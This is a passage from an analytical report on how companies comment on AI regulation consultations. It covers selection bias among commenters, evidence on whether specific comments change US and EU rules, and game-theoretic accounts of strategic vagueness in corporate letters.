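Comparing comments leaves out the companies that didn't send any. In the Dodd-Frank data, 12 per cent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions, which are non-profit. Credit unions that commented had average assets of about $675 million, against $183 million for those that didn't. Among listed companies, size mattered less than one might expect. The predicted chance of commenting doubled from about 7 per cent for a company worth $1 billion to 14 per cent for one worth $1 trillion.

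Selection could make small companies look more specific than they usually are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 small companies have a detailed objection to a rule. Twenty-five of those 50 comment, as do ten of the other 950, so 25 of the 35 comments (71 per cent) are specific. Of 100 large companies, 40 have a detailed objection, and all 40 comment. Another 40 comment without having one, because their policy staff comment on most proposals, which makes 40 of the 80 comments (50 per cent) specific. A larger share of the small companies' comments is specific, even though a large company is eight times as likely to have a detailed objection.

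An official deciding how to read a docket needs to know about the comments that arrived, but an agency that wants to know whether it is missing small companies' problems also needs to know about the companies that did not comment. Carpenter and colleagues could compare commenters with non-commenters because financial regulators have lists of the banks they supervise. No comparable list exists of all the companies that AI rules would affect, so Tallberg and colleagues could not have done the same for the White Paper.

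Trade associations complicate both comparisons. A small company may not comment because its association has already made its point, while a large one may send its own letter and also help write the association's. Some associations represent companies of every size. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) said its members included large industrial companies and start-ups that work with hospitals, so its letter belongs in neither group.

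Companies may also share text. Carvão and colleagues quote both ServiceNow and Johnson & Johnson as asking for "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards". Unless one of the quotations is misattributed, the two companies probably drew on a common source, perhaps an association's draft. A study that counted their letters as two independent observations would overstate its evidence.

### A comparison that would answer the question

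A good study would start with consultations that drew both large and small companies, including some with a draft text and some without. Coders would apply the checklist to a sample of objections from each letter, with the company's name hidden. Researchers would record employees, revenue and whether the company develops AI as separate facts, all from the year of the comment. They could then fit a model such as this one for each element:

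log odds of naming the provision = consultation effect + a × log₁₀(employees) + b × AI developer + c × association member + company effect

The consultation effect lets the model compare companies answering the same request. The company effect allows for companies that write in a similar way every time. The number *a* measures how the odds of naming the provision change with company size. If it were 0.2, a company with ten times as many employees would have about 1.22 times the odds, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 55 per cent. Researchers should estimate *a* separately for consultations with and without a draft, because lawyers may help much more when there is a text to edit.

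A simple comparison of large and small firms needs about 390 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 per cent. Several objections from one letter count as one company, since the same people wrote them.

Researchers should analyze letters from associations separately, grouped by whether the members are mostly small, mostly large or mixed. Many associations publish member lists, so researchers could also check whether companies write less specific letters when their association has commented in the same consultation. If so, a small company that sends a vague letter may simply have left the details to its association.

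Companies that don't comment are the hardest to study. An agency could draw a random sample of small companies from a business register and ask them the same questions as everyone else. If they described problems that no volunteer had raised, the agency would know that its open consultation was missing those problems. If the agency also offered a random half of the sample help with the legal text, it could test whether small companies lack specific objections or only the time and legal knowledge to write them down.

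## Whether specific comments change rules

Writing a specific comment takes time and may reveal information that a company would rather keep private, so companies have more reason to write one if officials are more likely to act on it. To test whether they are for AI rules, researchers would have to score how specific each request was and check which ones the government adopted. Apparently no one has done this. The best evidence comes from US rulemaking, where researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final one, but most have studied which groups succeed rather than how specific their comments were.

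### Business influence

Scholars cite Golden (1998), an early study of interest groups in rulemaking, for different conclusions. Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019) lists it among works arguing that agencies make few, if any, major changes during the comment process. Libgober and Rashin cite it as evidence that comments frequently change rules, and Dwidar and Thomas (2024) cite it as evidence that officials often copy wording that commenters suggest. These readings are compatible if agencies accept many small changes and few large ones. That pattern would favour specific comments, because a request for a small change usually has to identify the words to change.

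Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that this influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. The Center for Progressive Reform describes a study, probably the same one, that covered 40 rules from four workplace and transport agencies and in which businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments.

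Businesses may have succeeded because their comments were more detailed, because they sent more of them, or because they had more political power. These explanations are hard to separate, since most detailed comments come from business. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated companies wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and also dominated informal meetings with officials. The groups the rules would protect filed only a few general comments.

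Another of Yackee's studies comes closer to measuring specificity. Human coders read almost 1,500 comments on 40 rules, recorded the main changes each comment requested, and checked whether the final rules included them. The final rules often included interest groups' specific recommendations. But this method can't show whether vague comments do worse, because they give coders no particular change to look for.

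Success also depends on the kind of change a commenter wants. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive comments succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied to comments on a rule's legal basis in much more detail than to others but rarely changed the policy in response. Clarifications may succeed because they require little of the agency, so their success doesn't prove that precise writing persuades officials.

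### What officials do with a comment

Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued data and technical recommendations. But officials can value a company's data without changing the rule, and the survey covers only one agency.

The way the EPA processes comments gives a more practical reason to be specific. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) reports that staff or contractors divide long comments into parts and match each part with the section of the rule it would change. The staff member responsible for that section then deals with it. Contractors may know less about the rule than agency staff, and they occasionally assign a passage to the wrong section when the writer hasn't labelled it clearly. A company that writes "section 4(b)" is therefore more likely to reach the right person. The agency disregards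 comments it considers vague, and it can answer one that gives no evidence or reasoning by simply disagreeing.

Gehrke and Paz add that the EPA responds particularly to comments that supply data and analyses missing from its own work. These changes usually concern technical or legal details, and the agency rarely adopts a fundamentally different approach. So a company that can accept the rule's basic approach has more to gain from a detailed comment than a company that wants a different one.

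Research on letter-writing campaigns also suggests that detail helps. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, describes work by Balla and co-authors on 1,049 campaigns aimed at 22 EPA rules. The agency was more likely to refer to organisations' sophisticated comments than to form letters. Several kinds of change, such as a new effective date, matched the requests in sophisticated comments better than those in form letters. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* summarises similar research that found the EPA reviewed mass campaigns in detail but made no substantive changes because of them.

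*Policy Influence* argues against comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisation often sends both. Its lawyers provide the technical detail, and its supporters send form letters to show that people care about the result. The study therefore compares whole coalitions. It finds little evidence that pressure campaigns directly increase a coalition's success, but coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. If a coalition with strong support in Congress submits a detailed comment, the comment might succeed mainly because of that support.

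### A reply is not a change

Agencies often discuss a comment in the final rule without acting on it. Tran and colleagues report that Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build records that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

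Researchers should therefore be cautious about using citations to measure influence. For example, *Why Comment* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, responded more to higher-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the SEC cited a comment in the final rule. If Love's pattern also holds for these comments, the SEC replied to many of the better ones without changing the rule.

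Love's figure describes citations, and agencies don't cite every comment they receive, so it shouldn't be read as a one-in-three success rate for comments either. It also doesn't show whether the cited comments that preceded a change were more specific than those that didn't.

### Following individual obligations

Fan and Yao tried to connect comments with changes at a much finer level, by following each obligation from the proposed rule to the final one. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings and worked in three steps:

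1. Extract the obligations. Software searched the proposed and final rules for terms such as "must", "may not" and "required to". GPT-5 then checked the results and split passages that contained several duties.
2. Match comments to obligations. Software picked out 398,509 pairs of a comment and an obligation with at least loosely similar text. The model judged whether each comment substantively addressed the obligation and whether it supported it, opposed it or suggested a modification. It found that 20,126 pairs, about 5 per cent, were real matches.
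3. Compare the proposed and final text. Software scored how similar each proposed obligation was to its closest match in the final rule. A score of at least 0.95 counted as unchanged, 0.85 to 0.95 as edited, 0.55 to 0.85 as modified, and anything lower as dropped. Fan and Yao call an obligation revised if the agency edited, modified or dropped it.

The first two steps performed well when Fan and Yao checked them by hand. In one rule, 63 of 66 extracted obligations were at least acceptable. On 100 pairs of comments and obligations, the model's judgements of whether the comment addressed the obligation closely matched the human coders' (kappa 0.82). Neither check measured how many obligations or matching comments the software missed.

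Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6 per cent. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters addressed, and 51.5 per cent of all the others. These percentages imply that the agency revised about 6,300 obligations in total. Even if it revised all 684 that commenters addressed, nearly nine in ten of its revisions concerned obligations that no matched comment mentioned. Fan and Yao suggest other causes for revisions, such as White House review, the agency's own technical work, deadlines and lawsuits.

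The true share of obligations that commenters addressed is probably higher. Many comments on the chosen rulemakings had their text only in an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 of these. Organisations often send their letters as PDFs, so the sample probably lacks many of the most detailed comments.

#### Comparing obligations in the same rulemaking

The gap between 69.0 and 51.5 per cent could arise even if comments had no effect. A controversial rulemaking may attract many comments and also be heavily revised because of a lawsuit or a change of administration. Its obligations would then tend to have both more comments and more revisions.

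Fan and Yao therefore compared heavily addressed obligations with others in the same rulemaking. The heavily addressed ones had 1.54 times the odds of revision, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.83 to 2.87. For an obligation that otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of revision, the best estimate is 61 per cent, with a plausible range of 45 to 74 per cent. The data are consistent with a substantial effect, no effect or a slightly negative one.

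Revision also doesn't mean that commenters got what they wanted. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that could easily be chance. Some obligations are in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. If comments worked like votes, one would expect the EPA to revise opposed obligations more often than supported ones.

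The study also does not compare specific comments with vague ones. To count as a match, a comment has to engage with a particular obligation, which is close to the "provision" element of the checklist. A bare complaint about the 72-hour deadline could then count as much as the invented comment B, which reports how long investigations take and proposes a replacement.

#### When similar text means a different duty

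The third step failed an important test, in which Fan and Yao read 150 pairs of proposed and final obligations without seeing the software's labels. They classed a change as substantive if a regulated company would have to behave differently under the final version, and as editorial otherwise.

The two readers agreed well on this distinction (kappa 0.82), but the software's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappa 0.137). At most a fifth of the obligations the software labelled as edited had only editorial changes. In most of the others, the EPA changed what companies had to do while keeping most of the words.

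Comment B shows why this happens. If an agency replaced "72 hours" with "30 days" in section 4(b), the company would have ten times as long to report, but almost all the text would stay the same. Rewriting the sentence in plainer English might change most of the words without changing the company's duties. Text similarity is therefore especially likely to miss the success of a very specific comment, which may ask to change only one number.

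The results also depended on section numbers. When the software matched obligations only within the same section, it labelled 61.8 per cent as modified, because the EPA often renumbers provisions. When it could match across sections, the share was 27.4 per cent. The comparison of 69.0 with 51.5 per cent hardly changed when Fan and Yao corrected the audited labels, because it doesn't depend on separating editorial changes from substantive ones.

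A comparison between organisations and individuals did depend on whether the changes were editorial or substantive. After the correction, organisations were the majority of commenters on 13 of 15 obligations with editorial changes and 57 of 100 with substantive changes. This seems to conflict with the idea that organisations win the important changes, but Fan and Yao guessed the type of commenter from the comment's title. Under a stricter method, organisations were the majority on only four obligations, too few for any conclusion.

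Dwidar and Thomas measured influence in a related way, using plagiarism detection software to find wording that comments share with final rules. This works well when officials copy a suggestion word for word, but it would miss requests the agency adopted in its own words. Phrases that commenters took from the proposed rule could also create false matches.

### Writing for the court

A company can benefit from a detailed comment even if the agency rejects it. For decades, courts considered an agency's failure to answer comments when judging whether a rule was arbitrary. Levin (2025) explains that in *Perez*, the Supreme Court recast the duty to respond as a procedural requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act.

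A guide from the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) describes how opponents of a rule can use the agency's duty to answer significant points. An agency that ignores one risks losing in court, so a substantive comment can create a legal weakness just by being in the docket. The agency may drop a controversial part of a rule if it can't write an adequate answer in time. It has to answer distinct arguments but not every letter, and it need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. A hundred companies that send the same general complaint therefore gain little legal advantage over one company.

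This may partly explain the huge submissions that Holm and Goodwin describe as "packing the record". Gehrke and Paz write that industry and large environmental groups use detailed comments to make genuine suggestions and to prepare for lawsuits. The EPA's lawyers search the comments for signs that commenters might sue, and they review the agency's draft replies.

Libgober and Rashin found few threats in companies' comments on financial rules. They coded 300 comments by organised interests on 30 rules from six agencies. About 80 per cent were purely informational, and richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones. Comments containing a legal threat came before virtually every lawsuit they examined, though very few threats led to a lawsuit.

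These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a company can prepare for a lawsuit without mentioning one, for example by submitting a cost estimate that the agency will have to answer. Coders would correctly classify that comment as informational, even if a lawyer had chosen every figure with a judge in mind. Only the company knows how much of the detail was meant for the court rather than the official. Libgober and Rashin also warn that courts and Congress may defer more to financial regulators than to other agencies, which would make threats less useful in their sample.

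A company preparing to challenge a rule in court may also give detail on everything except a solution. It needs to show that the agency ignored a serious problem, and suggesting an easy fix doesn't help its case. It could then write a letter that scores highly on the provision, the harm and the support but includes little about the replacement. Most AI consultations involve no rule to challenge, so companies don't have this reason to give detail.

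But comments can matter earlier. Yackee and colleagues studied 36 transport rules for which the department had asked for views before publishing a proposal. They found signs that early commenters influenced what the department proposed and blocked some regulations they didn't want. RFIs on AI come at a similar stage. A company that hopes to prevent a rule altogether has less need to name a provision or suggest wording, so being specific may help less at this stage, even if comments have more influence.

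### Company requests in the AI Action Plan

Dinesh compared seven AI companies' comments with the AI Action Plan, which the White House published five months after asking for comments. The table shows some of the companies' requests next to what the Plan contains.

| Request | Detail in the request | Result in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: easier permits for data centres | Names a nationwide permit and Section 404 of the Clean Water Act | Explores a nationwide permit under Section 404 |
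| OpenAI: less environmental review | Names the law and the type of exemption | New exemptions for certain data centre work |
| Amazon and Anthropic: government testing of AI models | Names national security as the purpose | Guidelines and support for evaluating models |
| Amazon and Google: federal law to override state AI laws | Complains of a "patchwork" | Less federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules |
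| OpenAI: looser limits on chip exports | Asks to move more countries into the top tier | Stronger enforcement of export controls |

Being specific was neither necessary nor sufficient for a request to get a favourable response. The complaints about state laws were among the vaguest passages in the companies' letters, but the Plan addressed the subject. In its request on exports, OpenAI named a rule and the change it wanted, but the Plan moved in the opposite direction.

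The detail in comments may have affected which policy tools the government chose. The Plan's permitting measures use the same legal instruments that Meta and OpenAI named. Companies also wanted federal law to override state law, but the Plan used funding instead. Dinesh describes this as "functionally enacting federal preemption", but a state that accepts the loss of funding can keep its law. A vague complaint may be enough when officials already agree with its aim, though the company then has less say over the remedy.

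Five requests are too few to establish that pattern, and resemblance doesn't show that the comments caused any of these measures. Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence because agencies must consider the comments they receive. That duty applies to notice-and-comment rulemaking, not to an RFI, and an agency can consider a request without adopting it.

The administration may also have wanted the same things before it read the letters. According to Yackee, President Trump had made regulatory overreach a popular campaign theme as early as 2016, so a promise to cut red tape can be explained without Google's letter. Companies can also anticipate what officials favour and ask for that, in which case their requests would often be met even if nobody read them.

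Some matches are also likely to be coincidental. The Plan has 30 policy goals, and the White House published more than 10,000 responses, so almost any measure in the Plan would probably resemble somebody's request. Dinesh attributes the Plan's support for open models largely to Meta because no other leading AI company in his sample discussed them. But IBM, which was not in that sample, also argued for open models in its response.

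Companies can also reach officials outside the comment process. Dinesh reports that Meta has spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying since 2020. If Meta's staff also discussed the nationwide permit with officials in a meeting, the company's influence might have come from that meeting rather than from the comment.

Meta's permit is still the most likely example of real influence in the table, because few people would independently think of such a narrow measure. To strengthen the case, a researcher would need to search all the responses and earlier government documents for the same idea, and ask officials where they got it. Dinesh treats the result on exports as a sign that industry influence has limits. But Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, so the Plan's position on exports went against what some companies wanted and was closer to what Anthropic wanted.

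### Administrative language in the EU AI Act

In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, Lake (2026) asks which kinds of claim from the 2020 White Paper consultation persisted into the AI Act. Respondents had uploaded 440 position papers, and Lake kept the 326 that passed language and content checks.

Lake wrote rules that search for word patterns and assign each matching sentence to a theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights, transparency or regulatory design. Lake gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. Software then put respondents with similar mixes of themes into six groups. Lake applied the same rules to the White Paper and the final Act, and measured how closely each group's mix of themes resembled the Act's.

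Claims about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility persisted more visibly than broad claims about values or economic strategy. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning that EU lawmakers have to write enforceable duties and workable procedures, so they can use ideas already in that form more easily than general principles. If this is right, a company that wants to protect innovation would do better to propose a procedure for testing new systems than to stress the value of innovation.

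The explanation is plausible, but the measurement makes some of the result almost inevitable. Any regulation must assign duties and name authorities, so the Act would contain a lot of administrative language even if the Commission had ignored every response. A useful check would be to apply the same measurement to other EU laws. If those laws matched the AI consultation's administrative claims just as closely, the result would reflect how EU laws are written and would be weak evidence about these responses.

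Administrative language also isn't necessarily specific. "Authorities should ensure effective oversight" is about administration but leaves open which authorities should do what, and for which systems. Conversely, Lake acknowledges that the classification rules may under-represent highly technical or legally nuanced claims, which are often the most specific. On average, the rules classified only about 9 per cent of the sentences in a paper.

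Lake claims only that the texts from 2020 correspond to the law, not that they influenced it. The law was adopted in 2024, after the Commission, Parliament and member governments had all worked on it. The same caution applies to the softer data requirement in Article 10(3).

### A fair comparison of vague and specific requests

Even a study with good data on outcomes could make vague comments look more successful than they are, because vague requests are easier to satisfy. For example, an agency might propose a 72-hour deadline and settle on 96 hours. A researcher might then count a commenter who asked for "proportionate" rules as successful and one who asked for 30 days as unsuccessful, even though the second commenter may have persuaded the agency to extend the deadline.

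Researchers could avoid this by recording how far each obligation moved in the direction the commenter wanted, using the same scale for both comments. They should list the requests and code how specific each one is before reading the final rule, so that the outcome can't affect the coding. They should also compare requests from similar companies within the same rulemaking, and include obligations that nobody mentioned. Without those unmentioned obligations, a study of the EPA could credit commenters with many revisions the agency would have made anyway.

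## Whether text analysis can reveal strategic vagueness

A specific comment is more likely to reach the right official and give that official something to use, yet many companies write vaguely, and some may do so on purpose. Vagueness is strategic when a commenter could have been more specific but expects to gain from being vague. This depends mostly on what the company knew and intended, which a reader of its comment can't observe.

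### Four premises

To conclude that a company was strategically vague, a researcher has to show four things:

1. The comment is vague.
2. The company knew more than it wrote.
3. The company could have written more at an acceptable cost.
4. The company expected to gain by not doing so.

Text analysis can show that a comment is vague, subject to measurement error, but it can't show from the comment alone whether the vagueness is strategic. Suppose two companies send the invented comment A, which says that overly broad reporting rules could stifle innovation. One is a start-up whose founder wrote the comment in ten minutes without reading the rule. The other is a large company whose lawyers estimated what every section would cost it and decided to keep the results to themselves. Only the large company is being strategic, but the words are identical, so any software that analyzes only the text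 must give both comments the same score.

A better model still couldn't distinguish strategic vagueness from innocent vagueness. It would need to learn from examples correctly labelled as one or the other, and only the people who wrote the comments could supply those labels. Researchers can use a language model to classify comments as evasive, but even if ten models classified a comment the same way, that would show only that it sounds evasive.

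The rest of a company's letter can offer slight evidence of whether a vague passage is strategic. OpenAI's March 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan compared approval times for security reviews in months, but its complaint about a "patchwork" of state AI laws named none that was in force. OpenAI's policy staff were evidently able to write a specific passage, so lack of skill is an unlikely reason for the vague one. But the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI knew of two state laws that conflicted.

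Vagueness is weak evidence of strategy, even if strategic companies write more vaguely than others. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 30 would gain by hiding details, and 24 of those write vaguely. Of the other 70, 42 also write vaguely, but for innocent reasons. So 24 of the 66 vague comments, or 36 per cent, come from companies that would gain by hiding details, compared with 30 per cent of comments overall.

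#### How far outside evidence can go

Google's Action Plan letter warned vaguely of a "fragmented regulatory environment" without naming a state, law or duty. Some evidence suggests that Google had more specific objections. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has compiled a table of AI companies' lobbying positions from letters and press reports. According to the table, Google opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and objected to requirements such as evaluating models before deployment. Google could therefore have added a sentence naming at least one duty it disliked without revealing a secret, because its opposition was already public.

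Showing that Google expected to gain from being vague is much harder. If it had named one bad law, officials might have dealt with that law alone, while a general complaint supports overriding all of them. But California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, so Google may have thought the bill was no longer worth mentioning. Or it may have assumed that the White House already agreed and needed no details. The letter is consistent with all three explanations, and only the people who drafted it could say which is right.

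### How a company can gain from vagueness

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which an informed sender advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. The model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) became the basis for research on "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't check.

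The standard example, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4*, adapts easily to a company and an official. Let *t* be the true burden of a rule on the company, from 0 to 1. The company knows *t*, while the official considers every value equally likely. The official chooses how lenient to make the rule, *a*, and wants leniency to match the burden. The company wants the rule to be more lenient than that by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants:

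official's loss = (*a* − *t*)²

company's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

If the bias is 0.1, the official can't rely on exact reports. If the official believed them, a company with a burden of 0.2 would have a reason to report 0.3. If the official expected this and subtracted 0.1, the company would add another 0.1, and the exaggeration would keep growing.

A cruder message can still work. Suppose the company says only whether its burden is "low" or "high", with a dividing line at *x*. An official who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + *x*)/2. A company exactly on the line must be equally happy with either choice, because otherwise companies close to the line would switch messages. Its preferred leniency, *x* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two:

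*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

*x* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line between low and high burdens is 0.3, and the official chooses a leniency of either 0.15 or 0.65. A company with a burden of 0.2 wants 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, the company truthfully reports a low burden. A finer scale wouldn't work, because each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, here 0.4, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the dividing line falls to 0 or below, and the company's messages convey no information.

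In the model, a well-informed company might write no more than "this would be very burdensome" because the official has good reason not to believe anything more precise. The company does better when the official knows more. Its average loss is about 0.093 if the official learns nothing, 0.041 with the two-level message and 0.010 if the official knows the exact burden. It would do best if the official could trust its figures, so even in this model a vague comment isn't a sign of successful concealment.

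#### When the model applies

Cheap talk can convey information only if the sender's bias is modest. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) points out that senders who know different facts must also want different decisions. If every company wants the weakest possible rule, however much a rule would burden it, all of them will make the same claim and an official will learn nothing from it.

Even such a company may be believable when it compares two things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so praise for either product on its own means little. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an official might believe a company about which of two duties is worse, even if the company would exaggerate the cost of both.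 This works only if the company gains equally from relief on either duty, and Wolitzky warns that such results may not hold if there are small differences in what the sender wants.

This could help explain why the companies and associations that commented on the AI Act named the articles they disliked but didn't say how large the harm would be. Another possible explanation is that they didn't know the costs.

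*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which facts can be checked, so senders can withhold them but can't lie about them. In Sobel's version, each company can prove that it isn't overstating its burden, for example by opening its accounts. The company with the highest burden does so, and the official then assumes that any company that stays silent has a lower burden. This gives the company with the next-highest burden a reason to prove its own, and so on until the official knows every company's burden.

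On that reasoning, an official should be suspicious of a company that complains about costs but provides no figures. But the reasoning works only if the official knows that companies have the figures and can easily release them. Otherwise, the official can't tell whether a company left out figures because the burden is low, because it never studied the costs, or because the figures are trade secrets.

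#### Choosing to be less clear

*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) comes closer to the everyday idea of choosing vague words. In its model, the receiver may misread the sender's message. Suppose the sender is a company responding to a consultation and the receiver is an official. The company's burden is either low or high, and the official thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it is high. The company picks a message between 0 and 1, and the official reads it with some random error.

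A high-burden company sends the message 1. If the conflict of interest is small enough, a low-burden company sends 0, which gives the official the best chance of recognising it. In one of Blume and Board's examples, where the two sides' interests differ considerably, the low-burden company sends 0.26 instead, so that the official mistakes it for a high-burden company more often. Blume and Board find that vagueness increases with conflict, although only in outcomes that meet a condition for stability.

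The model measures vagueness by comparing the sender's message with the one the receiver would have wanted that sender to choose. An official reading a comment can't make that comparison because they don't know the company's true burden. The model also implies that an agency could learn less by banning vague answers, because at some levels of conflict companies reveal something only when the language is imprecise.

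#### Motives other than misleading officials

A company or association may also be vague for reasons that have little to do with what the official believes. An association, for example, may need wording that all its members can accept. Members that want very different rules can all support "risk-based" regulation, but some might object if the association explained which systems it considered risky.

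A company that hasn't decided whether to release its next model openly has reason not to propose detailed rules for open models, because those rules might soon work against it.

Vague wording also helps companies avoid commitments. In the invented comment B, a company asks for 30 days to file a full incident report. If the agency agrees, the company can hardly complain later that 30 days is too short, and customers may ask for the same deadline in their contracts. A company can avoid both risks by asking only for "proportionate" deadlines.

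These motives all fit the definition of strategic vagueness, but they aren't equally troubling. An association that writes vaguely to keep its members together may have nothing to hide from the regulator.

### How a company can gain from detail

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes information capture, which is nearly the opposite of strategic vagueness. It is the use of excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulator's decisions. Wagner's main examples are US rules on pollution and toxic substances.

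The mechanism depends on the law, which requires an agency to consider everything it receives but doesn't require commenters to be brief. Courts tend to disregard general comments but expect agencies to answer detailed ones, so a company that may sue has reason to raise every possible objection with full documentation. As the record grows, groups with less money run out of time or expertise and drop out. A company can then win by exhausting its opponents, without persuading anyone. In one case Wagner cites, the record ran to more than ten thousand pages, and the court called it "a sump" of unfiltered material.

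Wagner adds that companies may overwhelm an agency by accident when they respond sensibly to the courts' demands for detail. The text of a huge, detailed submission, like that of a vague one, therefore doesn't reveal the writer's intent.

The incentives for information capture are weaker in most AI consultations because companies have nothing to challenge in court. The low citation rates in business comments also suggest that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical material. However, Tran and colleagues note that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

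Wagner also argues that much of the bargaining over US rules takes place before an agency publishes a proposal, in meetings that mostly leave no public record. Companies with useful information have the best access to these meetings. If AI companies behave the same way, a company that submits a vague public letter might already have given officials the details that the public lacks.

Wagner's theory makes strategy hard to detect. If companies can strategically use vague comments to conceal and detailed ones to overwhelm, then no comment could count as evidence against strategy, so researchers have to say in advance when they expect each. They could reasonably predict that companies will supply too much detail when courts can review the result and opponents have few resources, and too little when officials can't check a claim and nobody can sue.

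### Innocent explanations

A comment could be vague for at least five ordinary reasons other than strategy. Each makes one of the premises doubtful, and each would leave somewhat different gaps in the comment.

| Explanation | What it makes doubtful | Likely gaps in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | That the company expected to gain | General answers from most companies, whatever their interests |
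| No draft text | That the company knew more | No provision or replacement wording |
| Trade secrets | That the cost was acceptable | No cost figures or technical detail |
| Uncertainty about the technology | That the company knew more | No size of harm, especially for new systems |
| Lack of staff | That the company knew more, or that the cost was acceptable | Gaps throughout the letter, mostly from small companies |

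An agency that asks "What should the government do about AI?" invites a general answer, and a company that gives one may not realise that officials wanted figures. Companies also have a good reason not to cite a specific article when no draft has been published, though AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, proposed a full definition of AI months before the Commission published its own.

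Omissions that protect trade secrets are harder to classify. Withholding the cost of testing a model seems strategic, since the company does it deliberately and expects to benefit. But the company may be trying to keep the figure from competitors, not from the official, and disclosure could harm it badly, which is why the premise about acceptable cost matters. Secrecy is a poor reason for leaving out a section number or the wording a company would prefer.

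Critics of industry sometimes give too little weight to uncertainty. Xiao (2025) argues formally that people can express vague knowledge faithfully only in vague language. For example, an engineer may be sure that compliance would take more than three months but unable to say whether it would take ten or eleven, or eleven or twelve. There is no sharp point at which the estimate becomes wrong, so "most of a year" describes the engineer's knowledge better than "ten to twelve months." If a regulator insisted on a number, the company could supply one, but this would make the comment more precise without adding any knowledge.

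Lack of staff explains vagueness much more convincingly for a ten-person company than for Google, but even a large company has to choose where to spend its effort. Blume and Board mention effort and social norms against being too blunt as ordinary reasons for imprecision. A policy team that answers dozens of consultations a year may reuse a paragraph about innovation simply because nobody had time to write a better one.

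A passage can be vague for several reasons at once. For example, a company might not know what a rule would cost and also prefer not to be asked.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Research on AI comments has mostly measured positions, topics and citations. Tallberg and colleagues, Carvão and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues didn't test whether companies were vague on purpose. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines motives and tactics more directly, but the researchers coded 100 news articles, not comments. They found 249 instances of tactics that help companies capture regulation, and "Regulation stifles innovation" was among the most frequent arguments accompanying them. The researchers describe their work as descriptive and interpretive, and counting how often people make that argument can't show whether they had a more specific one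 available.

The following four tests would provide better evidence. Three compare each company with itself, which removes many of the differences between large and small companies or between developers and users of AI. The test of direct questions uses random assignment instead.

#### Public and non-public documents

If a company is vague in public but specific in a non-public document on the same subject, it must have known more than it told the public. The best available example is a seven-page white paper on the AI Act that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME obtained documents about the company's lobbying through freedom of information requests and published the white paper in June 2023, alongside Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

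OpenAI's paper is specific enough to propose replacement wording for part of the Act. One draft of the Act exempted a provider of general-purpose AI from high-risk duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, but the next paragraph withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. Under its proposed wording, a provider would keep the exemption by ruling out high-risk uses, periodically assessing the risk of misuse and taking reasonable steps to reduce it.

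OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they generated certain realistic audio and video, or text that readers could mistake for human writing. It wrote that the amendment could cover GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E, and asked lawmakers to rely on the transparency duties in Article 52 instead. Its third objection was that a safety update might count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment before release. The table applies the six-element checklist to these objections, again based on a single reading.

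| Element | Exemption for general-purpose AI | Generated content | Safety updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System or activity affected | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| How the harm arises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
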